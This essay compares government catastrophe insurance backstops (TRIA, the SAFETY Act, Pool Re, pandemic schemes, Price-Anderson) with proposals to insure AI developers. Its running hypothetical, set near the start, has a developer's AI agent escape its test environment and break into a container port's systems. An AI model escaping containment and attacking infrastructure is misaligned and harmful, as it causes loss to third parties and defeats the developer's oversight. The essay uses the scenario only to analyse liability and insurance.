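# Insuring Victims or Insuring Developers: Two Designs for Government Catastrophe Backstops

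## First-party and third-party insurance, and what a government backstop adds

Under a government catastrophe backstop, the state promises to pay the part of a very large loss that exceeds what private insurers, or an industry, must pay. The United States has had one for terrorism since the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002, and after 2020 several countries debated similar schemes for pandemics. These schemes mostly support insurance that businesses buy against their own losses. Most proposals for AI catastrophes would instead support insurance that covers AI developers against claims by the people their systems harm. Both designs can send roughly the same sum to the same victims, but they differ in who buys the policy and what the victim has to prove, and therefore in who has a reason to prevent the accident.

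Consider one accident under both arrangements. An AI developer is testing an agent, meaning a model that acts on computers without a person approving each step. The agent escapes the test environment, reaches the open internet and breaks into the software that a large container port uses to locate containers and direct its cranes. The port stops for three weeks and loses $1 billion in income and repairs. (All dollar figures for this port are hypothetical.)

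*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses a similar case, in which a model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes, as an example of a catastrophic AI accident. Cyberattacks can stop ports. Transnet, South Africa's state-owned ports operator, found malicious software on one of its systems on 4 December 2026 and declared force majeure two days later (Reuters, *South Africa's Transnet declares force majeure after cybersecurity incident*, 2026). Nobody has reported that AI played a part in that attack. In November 2026 the FBI warned that hackers were using an AI tool to automate attacks on several organisations at once, but it has not linked the tool to the attempted intrusions at American ports described in *Cyber Attacks Bombard US Ports With 'Thousands' of Hacks* (Matthews).

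### The port's own insurer pays

First-party insurance pays policyholders for their own losses. Suppose the port has bought such a policy to cover its losses from cyberattacks, including income lost while it is closed. The insurer sets the port's annual premium based on how well the port separates its networks, how much it earns in a day, and whether its staff could go back to handling containers by hand.

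When the cranes stop, the port files a claim. It has to show that an event covered by the policy occurred and how much it lost. It usually does not have to show who was behind the attack, which helps because finding out is slow. Three days after Transnet found the malware, a cybersecurity researcher at Stellenbosch University said only forensic analysis could establish how the breach occurred, according to ABC News' *South Africa's ports operator races to restore container terminal operations after cyberattack* (2026). The attacker's identity can matter if the policy excludes cyber warfare. Insurers have been adding such exclusions, and others for infrastructure outages, according to *Cyber Insurance* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

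The port bears the first $50 million. This is its retention, the part of a loss that stays with one party before the next layer pays. The insurer owes the next $250 million, but it has bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, and its reinsurers refund part of what it pays. Under the backstop, the government covers the last $700 million by paying the insurer, which passes the money to the port.

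The port's policy does not cover the losses of trucking firms waiting at the gate or exporters whose fruit is rotting. They may not be able to recover those losses from the port either, since a force majeure clause can excuse a company from some of its contractual obligations after an extraordinary event. Each of them needs its own first-party cover.

At this point the developer, whose agent did the damage, has paid nothing. That can change through subrogation, which lets an insurer that has paid a victim take over the victim's claim against whoever caused the loss. The port's insurer can therefore sue the developer. Whether the government can also sue to recover its $700 million depends on how legislators write the scheme.

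### The developer's insurer pays

Now suppose the port has no cyber policy and sues the developer. The developer has third-party (liability) cover, which pays what the policyholder legally owes to others it has harmed.

Here the developer pays the premium, and its insurer examines how the developer isolates models during tests, how fast its staff would notice an escape, and how many outsiders a failure could reach. The port's insurer prices the risk that this port will stop operating, whoever attacks it, whereas the developer's insurer has to price all the harm that the developer's models could do to others. That single policy has to cover every port, hospital and bank that the agent might break into.

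The claim is harder to make because the port must show that this developer's agent caused the stoppage and, under ordinary negligence law, that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but the port would still have to prove causation. If the port wins or the developer settles, the developer pays the first $50 million as its retention, its insurer and reinsurers pay the next $250 million, and the government pays $700 million. The port then receives the full $1 billion, $50 million more than it would have received through its own insurance, but it may wait years for the money, and it may lose the case. The truckers and exporters can also sue, subject to any limits the court places on claims for purely financial loss.

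With first-party cover, the government's $700 million replaced a victim's lost income, but with liability cover it pays off a debt that the developer owes. The state can also promise to pay the liable company's damages directly, without an insurer in between, which is known as indemnification. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) names both forms as models for AI risks that private insurers cannot carry: government reinsurance, as for terrorism, and government indemnification, as for American nuclear power.

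A large developer could probably pay $1 billion in damages without insurance, but an agent that can break into one port may break into others that run similar software. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Shen attack cyber risk scenario* describes a hypothetical virus that scrambles cargo records and closes up to 15 Asian ports, costing the economy between $40.8 billion and $109.8 billion. Suppose a developer with $30 billion in assets owes $110 billion in damages. It can lose only $30 billion, so it has no more reason to be careful than if the damages were $30 billion. Without insurance, the victims never receive the other $80 billion. A company that owns too little to pay the damages a court could order is called judgment-proof.

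GAO notes that businesses can buy cyber insurance that combines first-party cover for their own losses with third-party cover for their liability to customers. It is often unclear whether a liability policy would pay for an AI accident. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, reports that Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND reviewed American insurers' regulatory filings and found that most of the market neither explicitly covered nor explicitly excluded AI losses.

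The backstop in both versions is hypothetical too, at least in the United States. The federal terrorism programme pays for a cyberattack only if the Treasury certifies it as terrorism, and to qualify the attack must be violent or coercive. An incident caused by an agent that escaped from a test, with no human intent behind it, would be hard to classify as terrorism. In 2022 GAO asked the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security to assess jointly whether catastrophic cyberattacks warrant a federal insurance response. As of April 2026 they had not finished the assessment.

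### Why governments step in

Private insurance works because separate losses average out. Cummins (2005), in *Should the Government Provide Insurance for Catastrophes?*, shows with a simple model what happens when they don't. An insurer covers $N$ policyholders, each with losses of standard deviation $\sigma$, and it wants enough capital to keep its chance of insolvency below some target. If the losses are independent, the capital it needs per policy is

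$$\frac{z\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $z$ depends only on the target. This shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, so a big car insurer can charge little more than the average claim. If the losses tend to arrive together, with an average covariance $c$ between pairs of policyholders, the capital per policy becomes

$$z\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+\frac{N-1}{N}\,c}$$

which never falls below $z\sqrt{c}$, however many policies the insurer sells.

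Suppose each port's yearly loss has a standard deviation of $100 million and the insurer accepts a 1-in-200 chance of insolvency, so $z$ is about 2.58. With 100 independent ports, the insurer needs about $26 million of capital per port. With a correlation of 0.25 between ports, it needs about $131 million per port, and adding a million more ports would only reduce that to $129 million. Capital is expensive to hold, and at some point the premium needed to cover that expense exceeds what ports will spend and the market disappears.

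Reinsurance is the usual remedy. Tornadoes in the American Midwest are unrelated to tornadoes in Australia, so a reinsurer that covers both can average out losses that a local insurer cannot. Cyber losses are harder to spread this way, because companies far apart may depend on the same software or cloud provider. According to a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics, described by Hinton (2026) in *Swiss Re*, three firms controlled 70% of global cloud infrastructure in 2024, and one outage can set off simultaneous claims from otherwise unrelated policyholders. In the Asian ports scenario, a single virus would lead to claims from many kinds of business, with port operators making half of them, businesses along the supply chain 21% and cargo handlers 16%, as CPO Magazine reported.

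Catastrophes are also hard to price. An insurer needs enough past losses to estimate their average and spread, and it needs next year to resemble the years in its data. Cummins argues that terrorism meets neither condition, because attacks are rare, governments keep much of the relevant information secret, and terrorists change their tactics and move to less guarded targets. AI accidents plausibly share part of this problem, because a developer's next model may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

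The size of catastrophe losses is also a problem for private insurers. American property and casualty insurers held about $400 billion of capital in 2004, but that capital backed every car, home and workplace policy in the country, so only a fraction of it was available for any one catastrophe. Cummins cites an estimate that a severe earthquake in Tokyo could cost $2.1 trillion to $3.3 trillion. Most catastrophes are easier for a whole economy to bear. In the years that Cummins examined, insured catastrophe losses seldom amounted to much more than 0.3% of American GDP, and a government can spread a loss of that size over all its taxpayers.

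Insurers who cannot spread or price a risk tend to stop selling cover for it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused about $40 billion in insured losses, and insurers generally stopped covering terrorism afterwards. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) the following year.

Some economists doubt that this requires government involvement. Smetters (2005), in *Insuring Against Terrorism*, argues that insurance and capital markets can cover large terrorism losses if governments mostly leave them alone. Gron and Sykes, in *Terrorism and Insurance Markets*, question whether federal cover is wise and think it will probably arrive too late to help with the short-term disruption that prompts it. Cummins himself partly supports the sceptics, noting that a $100 billion loss is small relative to the world's securities markets and that insurers can tap those markets with catastrophe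 bonds, whose investors lose their money if the disaster happens. The Swiss Re study asserts that extreme cyber losses exceed private capacity "by definition". That seems too strong, since capacity depends on the price offered, and Swiss Re has a commercial interest in where the public layer begins. The case for a backstop is stronger for losses in the trillions, or for risks whose probability nobody can estimate, than for the closure of one port.

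### Who takes less care, who pays and who is disciplined

Once the state has agreed to pay above some threshold, three questions follow, and the port's case raises all of them.

Moral hazard is the weakening of the incentive to prevent a loss when someone else will pay for it. First-party cover gives the port less reason to spend money on spare servers, while liability cover gives the developer less reason to spend money on containing its agents. Insurers can counter this by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder (a retention), inspecting its precautions, refusing cover to the careless, or charging a risk-priced premium, which rises and falls with that policyholder's expected loss. But an insurer whose own exposure ends at $300 million has less at stake in the damage above that amount.

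If the chance of the accident is 1 in 100 each year, the government's $700 million layer costs $7 million a year on average. If the government charges nothing for it, taxpayers are giving that amount to whoever would otherwise have paid for the protection, the port in one version and the developer in the other. Even when someone does pay a premium, they may not bear its full cost. The port can raise its handling charges, which importers may pass on to shoppers, and the developer can raise its subscription prices or accept lower profits. Premium incidence means who finally bears the cost once prices, rents, wages and taxes have adjusted.

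The two types of cover also differ in what an accident costs the risk creator, the party whose activity makes the catastrophe possible or more likely (here, the developer). With first-party cover, the developer may lose nothing unless the insurer or the government uses subrogation. With liability cover, it loses its retention and probably faces a higher premium the next year, while the government absorbs most of the damages.

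A business can be both a victim and an injurer, and a backstop may help it in only one of those roles. Suppose the port had itself been using the developer's agent to schedule its cranes, and the agent wiped the container database. The port is now a deployer, a business that uses an AI model someone else built. It is a victim because it has lost income, and it may also be an injurer because truckers can say it should have supervised the agent. A backstop for first-party cover would help with the lost income but not with the truckers' claims. A backstop that covered only developers' liability would help the port if it could win a case against the developer, but might not help with the claims against the port itself.

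The government also has incentives. Cummins mentions an argument from the debate over terrorism insurance that the government should carry some of the cost of attacks because they are partly a side effect of its national security policy. A government that writes the safety rules for AI developers and also pays for damage above $300 million is in a similar position, because lax rules raise its expected costs. But the officials who write the rules don't pay those costs, which may not come due until long after they have left office.

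## Whose losses terrorism and pandemic schemes cover

TRIA mostly supports first-party cover, but it also supports insurance against claims by people hurt in an attack, and it leaves out many victims. Pandemic schemes and Pool Re, the British terrorism scheme, come closer to pure first-party cover.

### A TRIA claim, step by step

Suppose terrorists bomb the container port's cranes, and the port again loses $1 billion in repairs and income. It bears the first $50 million, and this time its policy is large enough to cover the other $950 million. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* explains that TRIA reimburses private insurers for part of what they pay out. The port therefore files an ordinary claim, and its insurer applies to the Treasury. The U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, the text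 of the law with its later amendments, sets out the terms of that reimbursement.

The Treasury Secretary must first certify the bombing as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General. The act must be violent, or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and the people who commit it must be trying to coerce the American public or government. The damage must occur in the United States, with a few exceptions for aircraft, ships and diplomatic premises. Property and casualty insurance losses must exceed $5 million. Nobody can challenge the Secretary's decision in court.

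President Obama called the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing an act of terror, but the losses in eligible lines of insurance were below the $5 million minimum, according to *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (Webel, 2022). No Treasury Secretary has ever certified an attack, so TRIA has never paid a claim and nobody knows how quickly it would.

Certification also depends on who attacked and why, which the port would not normally have to prove to its own insurer. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* summarises a 2025 report in which GAO found that many cyberattacks might fail the tests for danger, coercive intent or the location of the damage. GAO suggested that Congress may need a separate programme with clearer triggers if it wants to insure cyberterrorism.

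Once the Secretary has certified the attack, the Treasury pays insurers only if the industry's insured losses from certified acts that year exceed $200 million. This trigger is a threshold, not a layer of loss that insurers must absorb together. Suppose a small insurer's claims exceed its deductible by $40 million. The Treasury pays it nothing if the industry's losses come to $190 million, but pays 80% of that $40 million, or $32 million, if they come to $210 million.

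Each insurer also has its own deductible, which is the insurer's retention under the scheme. It equals 20% of the premiums that the insurer earned in the covered lines during the previous calendar year. Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer keeps 20%. If insurer $i$ has insured losses of $L_i$ in a year and earned premiums of $P_i$ the year before, the federal payment is

$$G_i = 0.8\,\max(0,\;L_i-0.2P_i)$$

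as long as the industry has passed the trigger and stayed below the annual cap.

If the port's insurer earned $2 billion in premiums, its deductible is $400 million. Of the remaining $550 million, the Treasury pays $440 million and the insurer $110 million. The insurer's total cost is $510 million before any private reinsurance. An insurer with $5 billion in premiums would get nothing from the Treasury, because its deductible would be $1 billion, more than the whole claim. For large insurers, the deductible usually matters more than the $200 million trigger.

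The scheme caps the insured losses it shares at $100 billion in any calendar year. Above that cap, neither the Treasury nor any insurer that has met its deductible pays anything. The Treasury decides how to divide the available money. If insured losses reached $150 billion, policyholders could expect to recover about two-thirds of their insured losses on average, and they would bear the rest. The cap protects insurers from insolvency by leaving part of the loss with the victims.

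A $100 billion loss that used up every insurer's deductible would cost the Treasury about $45 billion if those deductibles totaled $43.8 billion, which Webel reports was roughly 20% of all premiums in covered lines in 2020. The same loss concentrated among fewer insurers would cost the Treasury more, but always less than $80 billion. The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection, though it can recover money afterwards through surcharges on policies.

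### Where the 2026 renewal stands

The programme expires on 31 December 2027, and both chambers of Congress have voted to extend it to 2034. The House passed its bill, H.R. 7128, by 373 votes to 15 on 29 June 2026, according to Recamara (2026), in *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*.

The House bill would raise the certification floor from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. It would also give the Treasury 30 days after an attack to announce that it is considering certification, and another 90 days to decide. Hermann reports that the House Financial Services Committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would have raised the trigger to $250 million, cut the federal share to 70% and ordered a study of charging insurers an annual fee. The House seems to have little interest in moving more of the risk back to insurers.

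The Senate passed its own bill, S. 4395, by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). It differs from the House version on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). In early December Congress had not yet enacted either bill, but House leaders had scheduled a vote on the Senate's bill for 8 December (Newsroom America, 2026, *House to Vote on Postal Facility Namings, Stock Trading Ban*). If the House passes it unchanged, it goes to the president. Until one of the bills becomes law, the existing figures apply.

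Congress has let the programme lapse before, in December 2014. According to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Mike Crapo's office, insurers had already filed terrorism exclusions with state regulators in case of a lapse, and these took effect automatically. Crapo is a sponsor of the renewal and has an interest in stressing the danger of a gap, but the episode suggests that many insurers offer terrorism cover only because the backstop exists.

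### Claims against businesses

TRIA applies to "commercial lines of property and casualty insurance". Property insurance pays for damaged buildings and equipment, and commercial property policies often include lost income. Casualty insurance is mostly about what a business owes to other people. The U.S. Treasury text specifically includes three types of policy:

- excess insurance, which pays above the limit of another policy
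- workers' compensation
- directors' and officers' liability, which pays claims against a company's managers

It excludes the following:

- crop and livestock insurance
- private mortgage insurance and title insurance
- financial guaranty insurance from specialist insurers
- medical malpractice
- health and life insurance
- federal flood insurance
- reinsurance
- commercial car and truck insurance
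- burglary and theft
- surety bonds
- professional liability
- farm owners' multiple-peril policies

General liability insurance, which pays when a visitor sues a business over an injury, is in neither list. It qualifies because it is commercial casualty insurance that Congress did not exclude. The Treasury confirmed this by including "other liability" and "products liability" in its rules for the programme.

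At the port, these policies would pay different kinds of claims. Injured dockworkers would receive workers' compensation, which an employer owes whether or not it was careless. This is technically third-party cover because it pays what the port owes its employees. A visiting truck driver who lost a leg would instead have to sue the port and show, for example, that its guards had waved the bombers through. Shareholders might sue the directors for ignoring warnings. The insurer could count all of these claims, except any punitive damages, towards its losses under TRIA.

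Liability claims can make up a large share of insured losses from terrorism. Webel cites estimates that liability insurance accounted for 23% of insured losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001, compared with 34% for business interruption and 30% for property. If an attack today caused a similar mix of losses, the Treasury could reimburse insurers for many claims against businesses that had failed to prevent it.

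TRIA does not insure attackers against the consequences of the risk they create. Liability policies generally exclude harm that the policyholder intends, and TRIA preserves the liability of anyone who knowingly takes part in an attack. The United States can also use subrogation to seek to recover what it has paid out from those responsible. But a port with careless guards also makes an attack more likely to succeed, and TRIA supports its liability cover on the same terms as a careful port's. "Victim-side" therefore accurately describes how TRIA treats terrorists, but is less accurate for businesses that victims accuse of negligence.

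The federal backstop can also benefit manufacturers. If terrorists used a company's product in an attack and the victims sued the company, its products liability insurer could ask the Treasury for a share of the cost. In principle, the same could apply to an AI developer whose model helped terrorists plan the attack, provided that its policy covered such claims. But technology companies often insure against errors in their software through professional liability policies, which Congress excluded from the backstop in 2005.

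The scheme does less for households. Webel notes that it does not cover damage to private homes or personal cars, because people insure these through personal policies. If the explosion burns down a house near the port, the owner's insurer may still pay, but without federal help. The scheme also excludes health and life insurance. TRIA therefore helps individuals mainly through policies somebody else bought, either an employer's workers' compensation or the liability cover of a business they sue.

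Insurers must offer terrorism cover on terms that do not differ materially from their cover for other events, but they can keep general exclusions, such as one for radioactive contamination. Businesses can usually decline the terrorism cover, which leaves them outside the government backstop. About 78% bought it in 2019, according to Webel.

### The SAFETY Act

TRIA helps insurers pay liability claims but doesn't cap what each defendant owes. The SAFETY Act, which President George W. Bush signed in November 2002, a day before TRIA, does cap liability for companies that sell products or services to protect against terrorism. After the September 11 attacks, companies worried that if a scanner or vaccine failed to protect people from a terrorist attack, lawsuits could bankrupt its manufacturer. Congress feared that these companies would keep useful products off the market.

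A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which examines the technology and decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry. The department cannot require more than the seller can reasonably buy on the world market without distorting the product's price. If terrorists attack, the seller's total liability for claims involving the technology cannot exceed the required amount. Victims can't collect punitive damages, and a court must reduce their awards by what they receive from other sources, such as their own insurance.

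Suppose the port had bought an approved scanner that missed the bomb, and the department had required the scanner's manufacturer to carry $100 million of insurance. If victims prove $400 million in damages against the manufacturer, they can collect at most $100 million from it. The SAFETY Act limits the manufacturer's liability but provides no government backstop for the other $300 million, so the victims bear that loss unless someone else owes them compensation.

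The department also certifies some technologies, and the seller of a certified technology is presumed to have a complete defence. Victims can overcome that presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application. Under the department's rules, lawsuits over approved technology can be brought only against the seller, so no one could sue the port for failing to choose a better scanner. The protection does not cover anyone who commits or knowingly assists the attack.

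Services as well as machines can qualify for SAFETY Act certification. In 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel owned by MGM Resorts killed 60 people attending a concert. MGM later asked federal courts to declare that it was not liable to survivors, arguing that the concert's security company held a certification under the Act. MGM agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million before the courts resolved the argument. The Secretary of Homeland Security had never declared the shooting an act of terrorism.

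Unlike a terrorist or a reactor operator, the seller of a scanner is supposed to reduce the danger. A careless seller can still leave people less safe than they believe. But the main argument for limiting the seller's liability is that society wants more scanners, and that argument does not automatically apply to companies whose products create the danger.

### Pandemic schemes

A pandemic usually has no identifiable risk creator to insure or sue. Before 2020, business interruption policies commonly required physical damage to the premises, and many American insurers had added virus exclusions after the SARS outbreak of 2003. When governments closed shops and restaurants because of Covid-19, many owners' policies did not cover their losses.

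Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act in May 2020. It used TRIA's structure but offered insurers much more generous terms. The government would share losses once the industry's insured losses from a declared public health emergency exceeded $250 million. An insurer's deductible would be 5% of its previous year's premiums, and the government would pay 95% of losses above that, up to a cap of $750 billion. An insurer with a $100 million deductible and $1 billion in claims would receive $855 million.

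Joining would be voluntary, but insurers that joined would have to offer pandemic cover in their business interruption policies. They would pay businesses for lost income and event organisers for cancellations, then claim reimbursement from the Treasury. The bill applied only to future emergencies, so it would not have helped businesses that Covid-19 had already closed.

Most of the insurance industry wanted no share of the risk. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association estimated that closures were costing small businesses more than $250 billion a month, while American property and casualty insurers held roughly $800 billion of capital to cover claims of every kind. Together with two other trade groups, it proposed a Business Continuity Protection Program, under which the government would bear the entire loss and insurers would only help sell and administer the protection.

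A business would buy this protection in advance. After a presidential emergency declaration, it would receive up to 80% of its payroll and other operating expenses for up to three months, without documenting its losses as in an ordinary insurance claim. There would be no industry trigger, insurer deductible or percentage split, because insurers would bear none of the losses. The insurer Chubb proposed a compromise in which private insurers would bear a modest share.

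Congress enacted none of these plans. It had already created the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave businesses about $800 billion in loans that the government mostly forgave. The program was emergency aid rather than insurance, because no business had paid for it beforehand.

Britain did create working schemes, though for narrow sectors. Film and television producers couldn't insure against Covid-19 in 2020, and without insurance they struggled to finance new productions. The government set aside £500 million for the Film and TV Production Restart Scheme, and no private insurer shared the losses. If an actor caught the virus and filming stopped, the scheme compensated the production company for the cost of delaying or abandoning the project, up to £5 million per production.

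The Live Events Reinsurance Scheme, which ran from September 2021 to September 2022, worked more like a conventional backstop. Insurers sold policies to event organisers, and the government reinsured those policies. They paid if new Covid-19 restrictions made an event illegal, but not if a performer fell ill or too few people bought tickets.

All of these are first-party schemes. The Pandemic Risk Insurance Act would have helped a restaurant replace its lost income, but would not have helped it pay a customer who claimed to have caught the virus there. If a laboratory accident started a pandemic, the laboratory, as the risk creator, might be able to claim for its own lost income under such a scheme, but the scheme would not help it pay other people's claims against it.

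### Pool Re

British insurers and the government set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings in London drove reinsurers out of the market. It reinsures the companies that insure commercial property in England, Wales and Scotland, and the Treasury guarantees that it can pay. The policyholders are businesses and landlords, who are paid for damaged buildings and lost income. A 2019 law also allowed Pool Re to cover some income lost without physical damage, such as when a police cordon keeps customers away from a shop. Pool Re doesn't cover private individuals' home insurance. It also doesn't cover injured people's claims against a landlord, although TRIA can support such claims in the United States.

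| Scheme | Insured party | Type of loss | Is the risk creator insured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIA (US, in force) | Businesses with commercial policies; the Treasury reimburses their insurers | Property damage, lost income, workers' compensation and liability to others | Not the attacker; possibly a careless business or a manufacturer whose product the attacker used |
| SAFETY Act (US, in force) | Sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology, through private liability insurance | Liability to others, which the law limits; no government payment | No |
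| Pool Re (Great Britain, in force) | Businesses and landlords | Damage to commercial property and lost income | No |
| Pandemic Risk Insurance Act (US, proposed in 2020) | Businesses and event organisers | Lost income and cancelled events | Usually none exists; no cover for its liability |
| Business Continuity Protection Program (US, proposed in 2020) | Businesses | Payroll and operating expenses | Usually none exists; no cover for its liability |
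| Film and TV Production Restart Scheme (UK, closed) | Production companies | Delayed or abandoned filming | Usually none exists; no cover for its liability |
| Live Events Reinsurance Scheme (UK, closed) | Event organisers | Costs of events that new restrictions made illegal | Usually none exists; no cover for its liability |

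## Who would be insured under the AI proposals

Most of the AI proposals that would insure developers are modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents. Businesses that use AI models have a different problem, because insurers have begun to exclude AI from their existing policies.

### What Price-Anderson promises

In 1956 a nuclear industry spokesperson told Congress that private companies would leave the field unless Congress limited their liability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the following year. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, proposes a similar system for AI and explains how the nuclear system pays claims.

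A company that runs a commercial reactor must buy as much liability insurance as is available, about $500 million for each site. If an accident causes more harm than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to $131 million for each of its reactors. Operators pay nothing into this second layer of coverage before an accident. With roughly 100 reactors, the two layers total just over $13 billion. The nuclear regulator adjusts the contribution for inflation, so the total has probably risen since Henson wrote.

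After a serious accident, operators waive most of their defences. Victims have to prove only that the accident harmed them and how much they lost. The operator's cover pays for the whole loss, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident.

Suppose an accident causes $20 billion of harm. The operator's insurer and the rest of the industry pay about $13 billion. The Act limits liability to that amount, so nobody legally owes the other $7 billion.

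Under Price-Anderson, Congress has promised only to consider paying that remainder, whereas TRIA commits the Treasury to a formula before any attack happens. A Senate report on the 1988 amendments, which Henson quotes, states that Congress would have to "review the situation" and decide what to do about further compensation. Congress might well vote to pay the $7 billion. Some AI papers, however, describe the government as paying it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls Price-Anderson a three-tier scheme whose third tier the government covers.

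Under the 1957 Act, the government promised up to $500 million on top of private insurance. Congress chose the figure fairly arbitrarily, and Senator Clinton Anderson wanted a sum that would not frighten "the country or the Congress to death". Amendments in 1975 began replacing this federal layer with contributions from operators. Operators of large commercial reactors no longer get the $500 million indemnity, although Henson's article lists it as an extra layer for each accident. It still applies to licensees whose required cover is less than $560 million, mainly those with small research reactors. The government also indemnifies contractors at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites.

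An AI law that copied the current rules for commercial reactors would not guarantee any federal payment. A proposal for a Price-Anderson system in which the government pays for losses above private insurance is closer to the original 1957 act.

No American accident has exhausted the first layer. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and the system eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. That is decent evidence that the first layer can pay quickly, but it doesn't show whether contributions from a hundred reactors would arrive after a disaster.

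Price-Anderson provides only third-party cover. Operators must separately carry $1.06 billion of first-party insurance to clean up their own sites.

### Insuring the developer

Trout's 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent applies nuclear liability rules to AI almost directly. The rules would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define these by the size of the loss, the way the model failed, the type of threat (a biological weapon, for example), or damage to critical infrastructure.

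The developer's liability for such an event would be strict, exclusive and limited, and the developer would have to insure it. Exclusive liability means that if an escaped agent shut down the container port, truckers and exporters could sue only the developer, even if the port's own security was poor. Trout and colleagues note that such rules usually restrict only whom victims can sue, so the developer could still try to recover some of the money from the port.

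The liability cap is the hardest part to defend to victims. Trout argues that a developer's assets already limit what victims can collect, so a cap set well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would leave victims better off than unlimited liability the developer can't pay. Without a cap, premiums would also be prohibitive. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would mostly lead developers to reduce their activity rather than take more care.

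This argument depends on developers being able to buy the insurance. If the cap were $200 billion and commercial insurers would sell only a few hundred million dollars of cover, nearly all of the protection would have to come from somewhere else.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers directly for risks that private insurers can't carry. Any company training a model above a threshold of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, based on a survey of experts' risk estimates. Trout prefers this to TRIA-style reinsurance because the government could influence the developer's incentives directly. For the most extreme risks, though, the fee would be a tax rather than a premium because, as Trout acknowledges, governments couldn't pay damages for human extinction either.

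In 2025 Trout proposed a narrower mandate requiring a few frontier developers to insure against specific catastrophic risks. They could not meet this requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that covers only the business that owns it, because the largest developers would then self-insure. Trout would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they didn't, the state could make commercial insurers pool the risk through a joint underwriting association.

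Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, puts compulsory private insurance and a federal backstop into one scheme with three tiers:

- liability insurance that every frontier developer must buy
- an industry pool for recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe
- federal reinsurance for rare, extreme losses

Stetler's pool resembles Price-Anderson less than it seems to, because it would handle routine losses, whereas nuclear operators contribute only after an accident has exhausted the private insurance. Unless the pool also paid for large losses, the federal layer would have to start where each developer's own policy ended. In the published article, Stetler keeps the three tiers and draws on nuclear power as well as crop insurance and health care, where frequent losses are normal.

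A proposal in Lawfare is closer to the nuclear industry layer. If a frontier developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the other frontier developers would have to cover the excess. Each company's share would depend on its risk, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

Each company's share depends heavily on how many companies there are. Nuclear operators divide roughly $13 billion among about 100 reactors. If five AI developers had to split $20 billion equally, each would owe $4 billion, about thirty times the contribution for one reactor. The largest could probably afford that, but a smaller laboratory might go bankrupt because of a competitor's accident. A catastrophe that frightened investors away from AI would also make it harder for all five to raise the money at once.

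Henson's 2024 proposal would cover more than catastrophes. It applies strict liability to AI uses that courts might consider abnormally dangerous. Its main example is a tool that hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care, and that favoured white patients over Black patients. AI companies would have to carry two layers of insurance, their own policies and then a shared fund, so that victims would not have to wait for years of litigation. The strict liability would apply only to harm to people, land or personal property, not to purely financial losses.

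The hospital example fits the nuclear model poorly because a biased tool harms patients gradually across many hospitals, while a reactor accident happens at a particular time and place. It would be difficult to say which harms to patients belonged to one event. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) adds a pricing model and government oversight to the plan, and again includes AI in health care and self-driving vehicles.

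*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which Trout wrote with 36 co-authors in July 2026, starts with a wider group of customers. It argues that companies building agents, businesses deploying them and developers of the underlying models all need both first-party and liability cover. The paper's authors come from insurers, universities and AI developers, although not all of them endorse every claim. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would benefit from a larger market.

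For catastrophes, however, the insured party is again the developer. The report outlines layers of cover for frontier AI, including private insurance, a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and finally the government. It suggests that private markets could absorb losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. In return for covering losses above that level, the government could require security measures, disclosure and premium contributions.

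### The CSIS paper's two backstops

The newest proposal mixes the two models. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen calls for "a TRIA-style backstop for catastrophic systemic AI losses". But in the detailed recommendations, he calls Price-Anderson the better template because TRIA works as a subsidy and may have made policyholders less careful.

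Each version could insure different people. Allen describes the TRIA-style version as federal reinsurance for certified AI catastrophes, above a retention borne by the insurance industry. It would reimburse insurers for claims under whichever policies Congress chose to include. The natural candidates are the policies that deployers buy, since much of the paper is about ordinary businesses losing their AI cover. These policies could cover both a deployer's own losses and its liability to customers.

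A Price-Anderson-style backstop for AI would need an equivalent of the reactor operator. Allen wants insurers and developers to keep a financial stake in preventing losses, which suggests that the developer would fill this role. But Allen also argues that the AI equivalents of reactors are the millions of places where businesses have built models into their work. If those businesses were the operators, tens of thousands of companies would have to contribute to the industry layer after every catastrophe, including many that had never used the model that failed.

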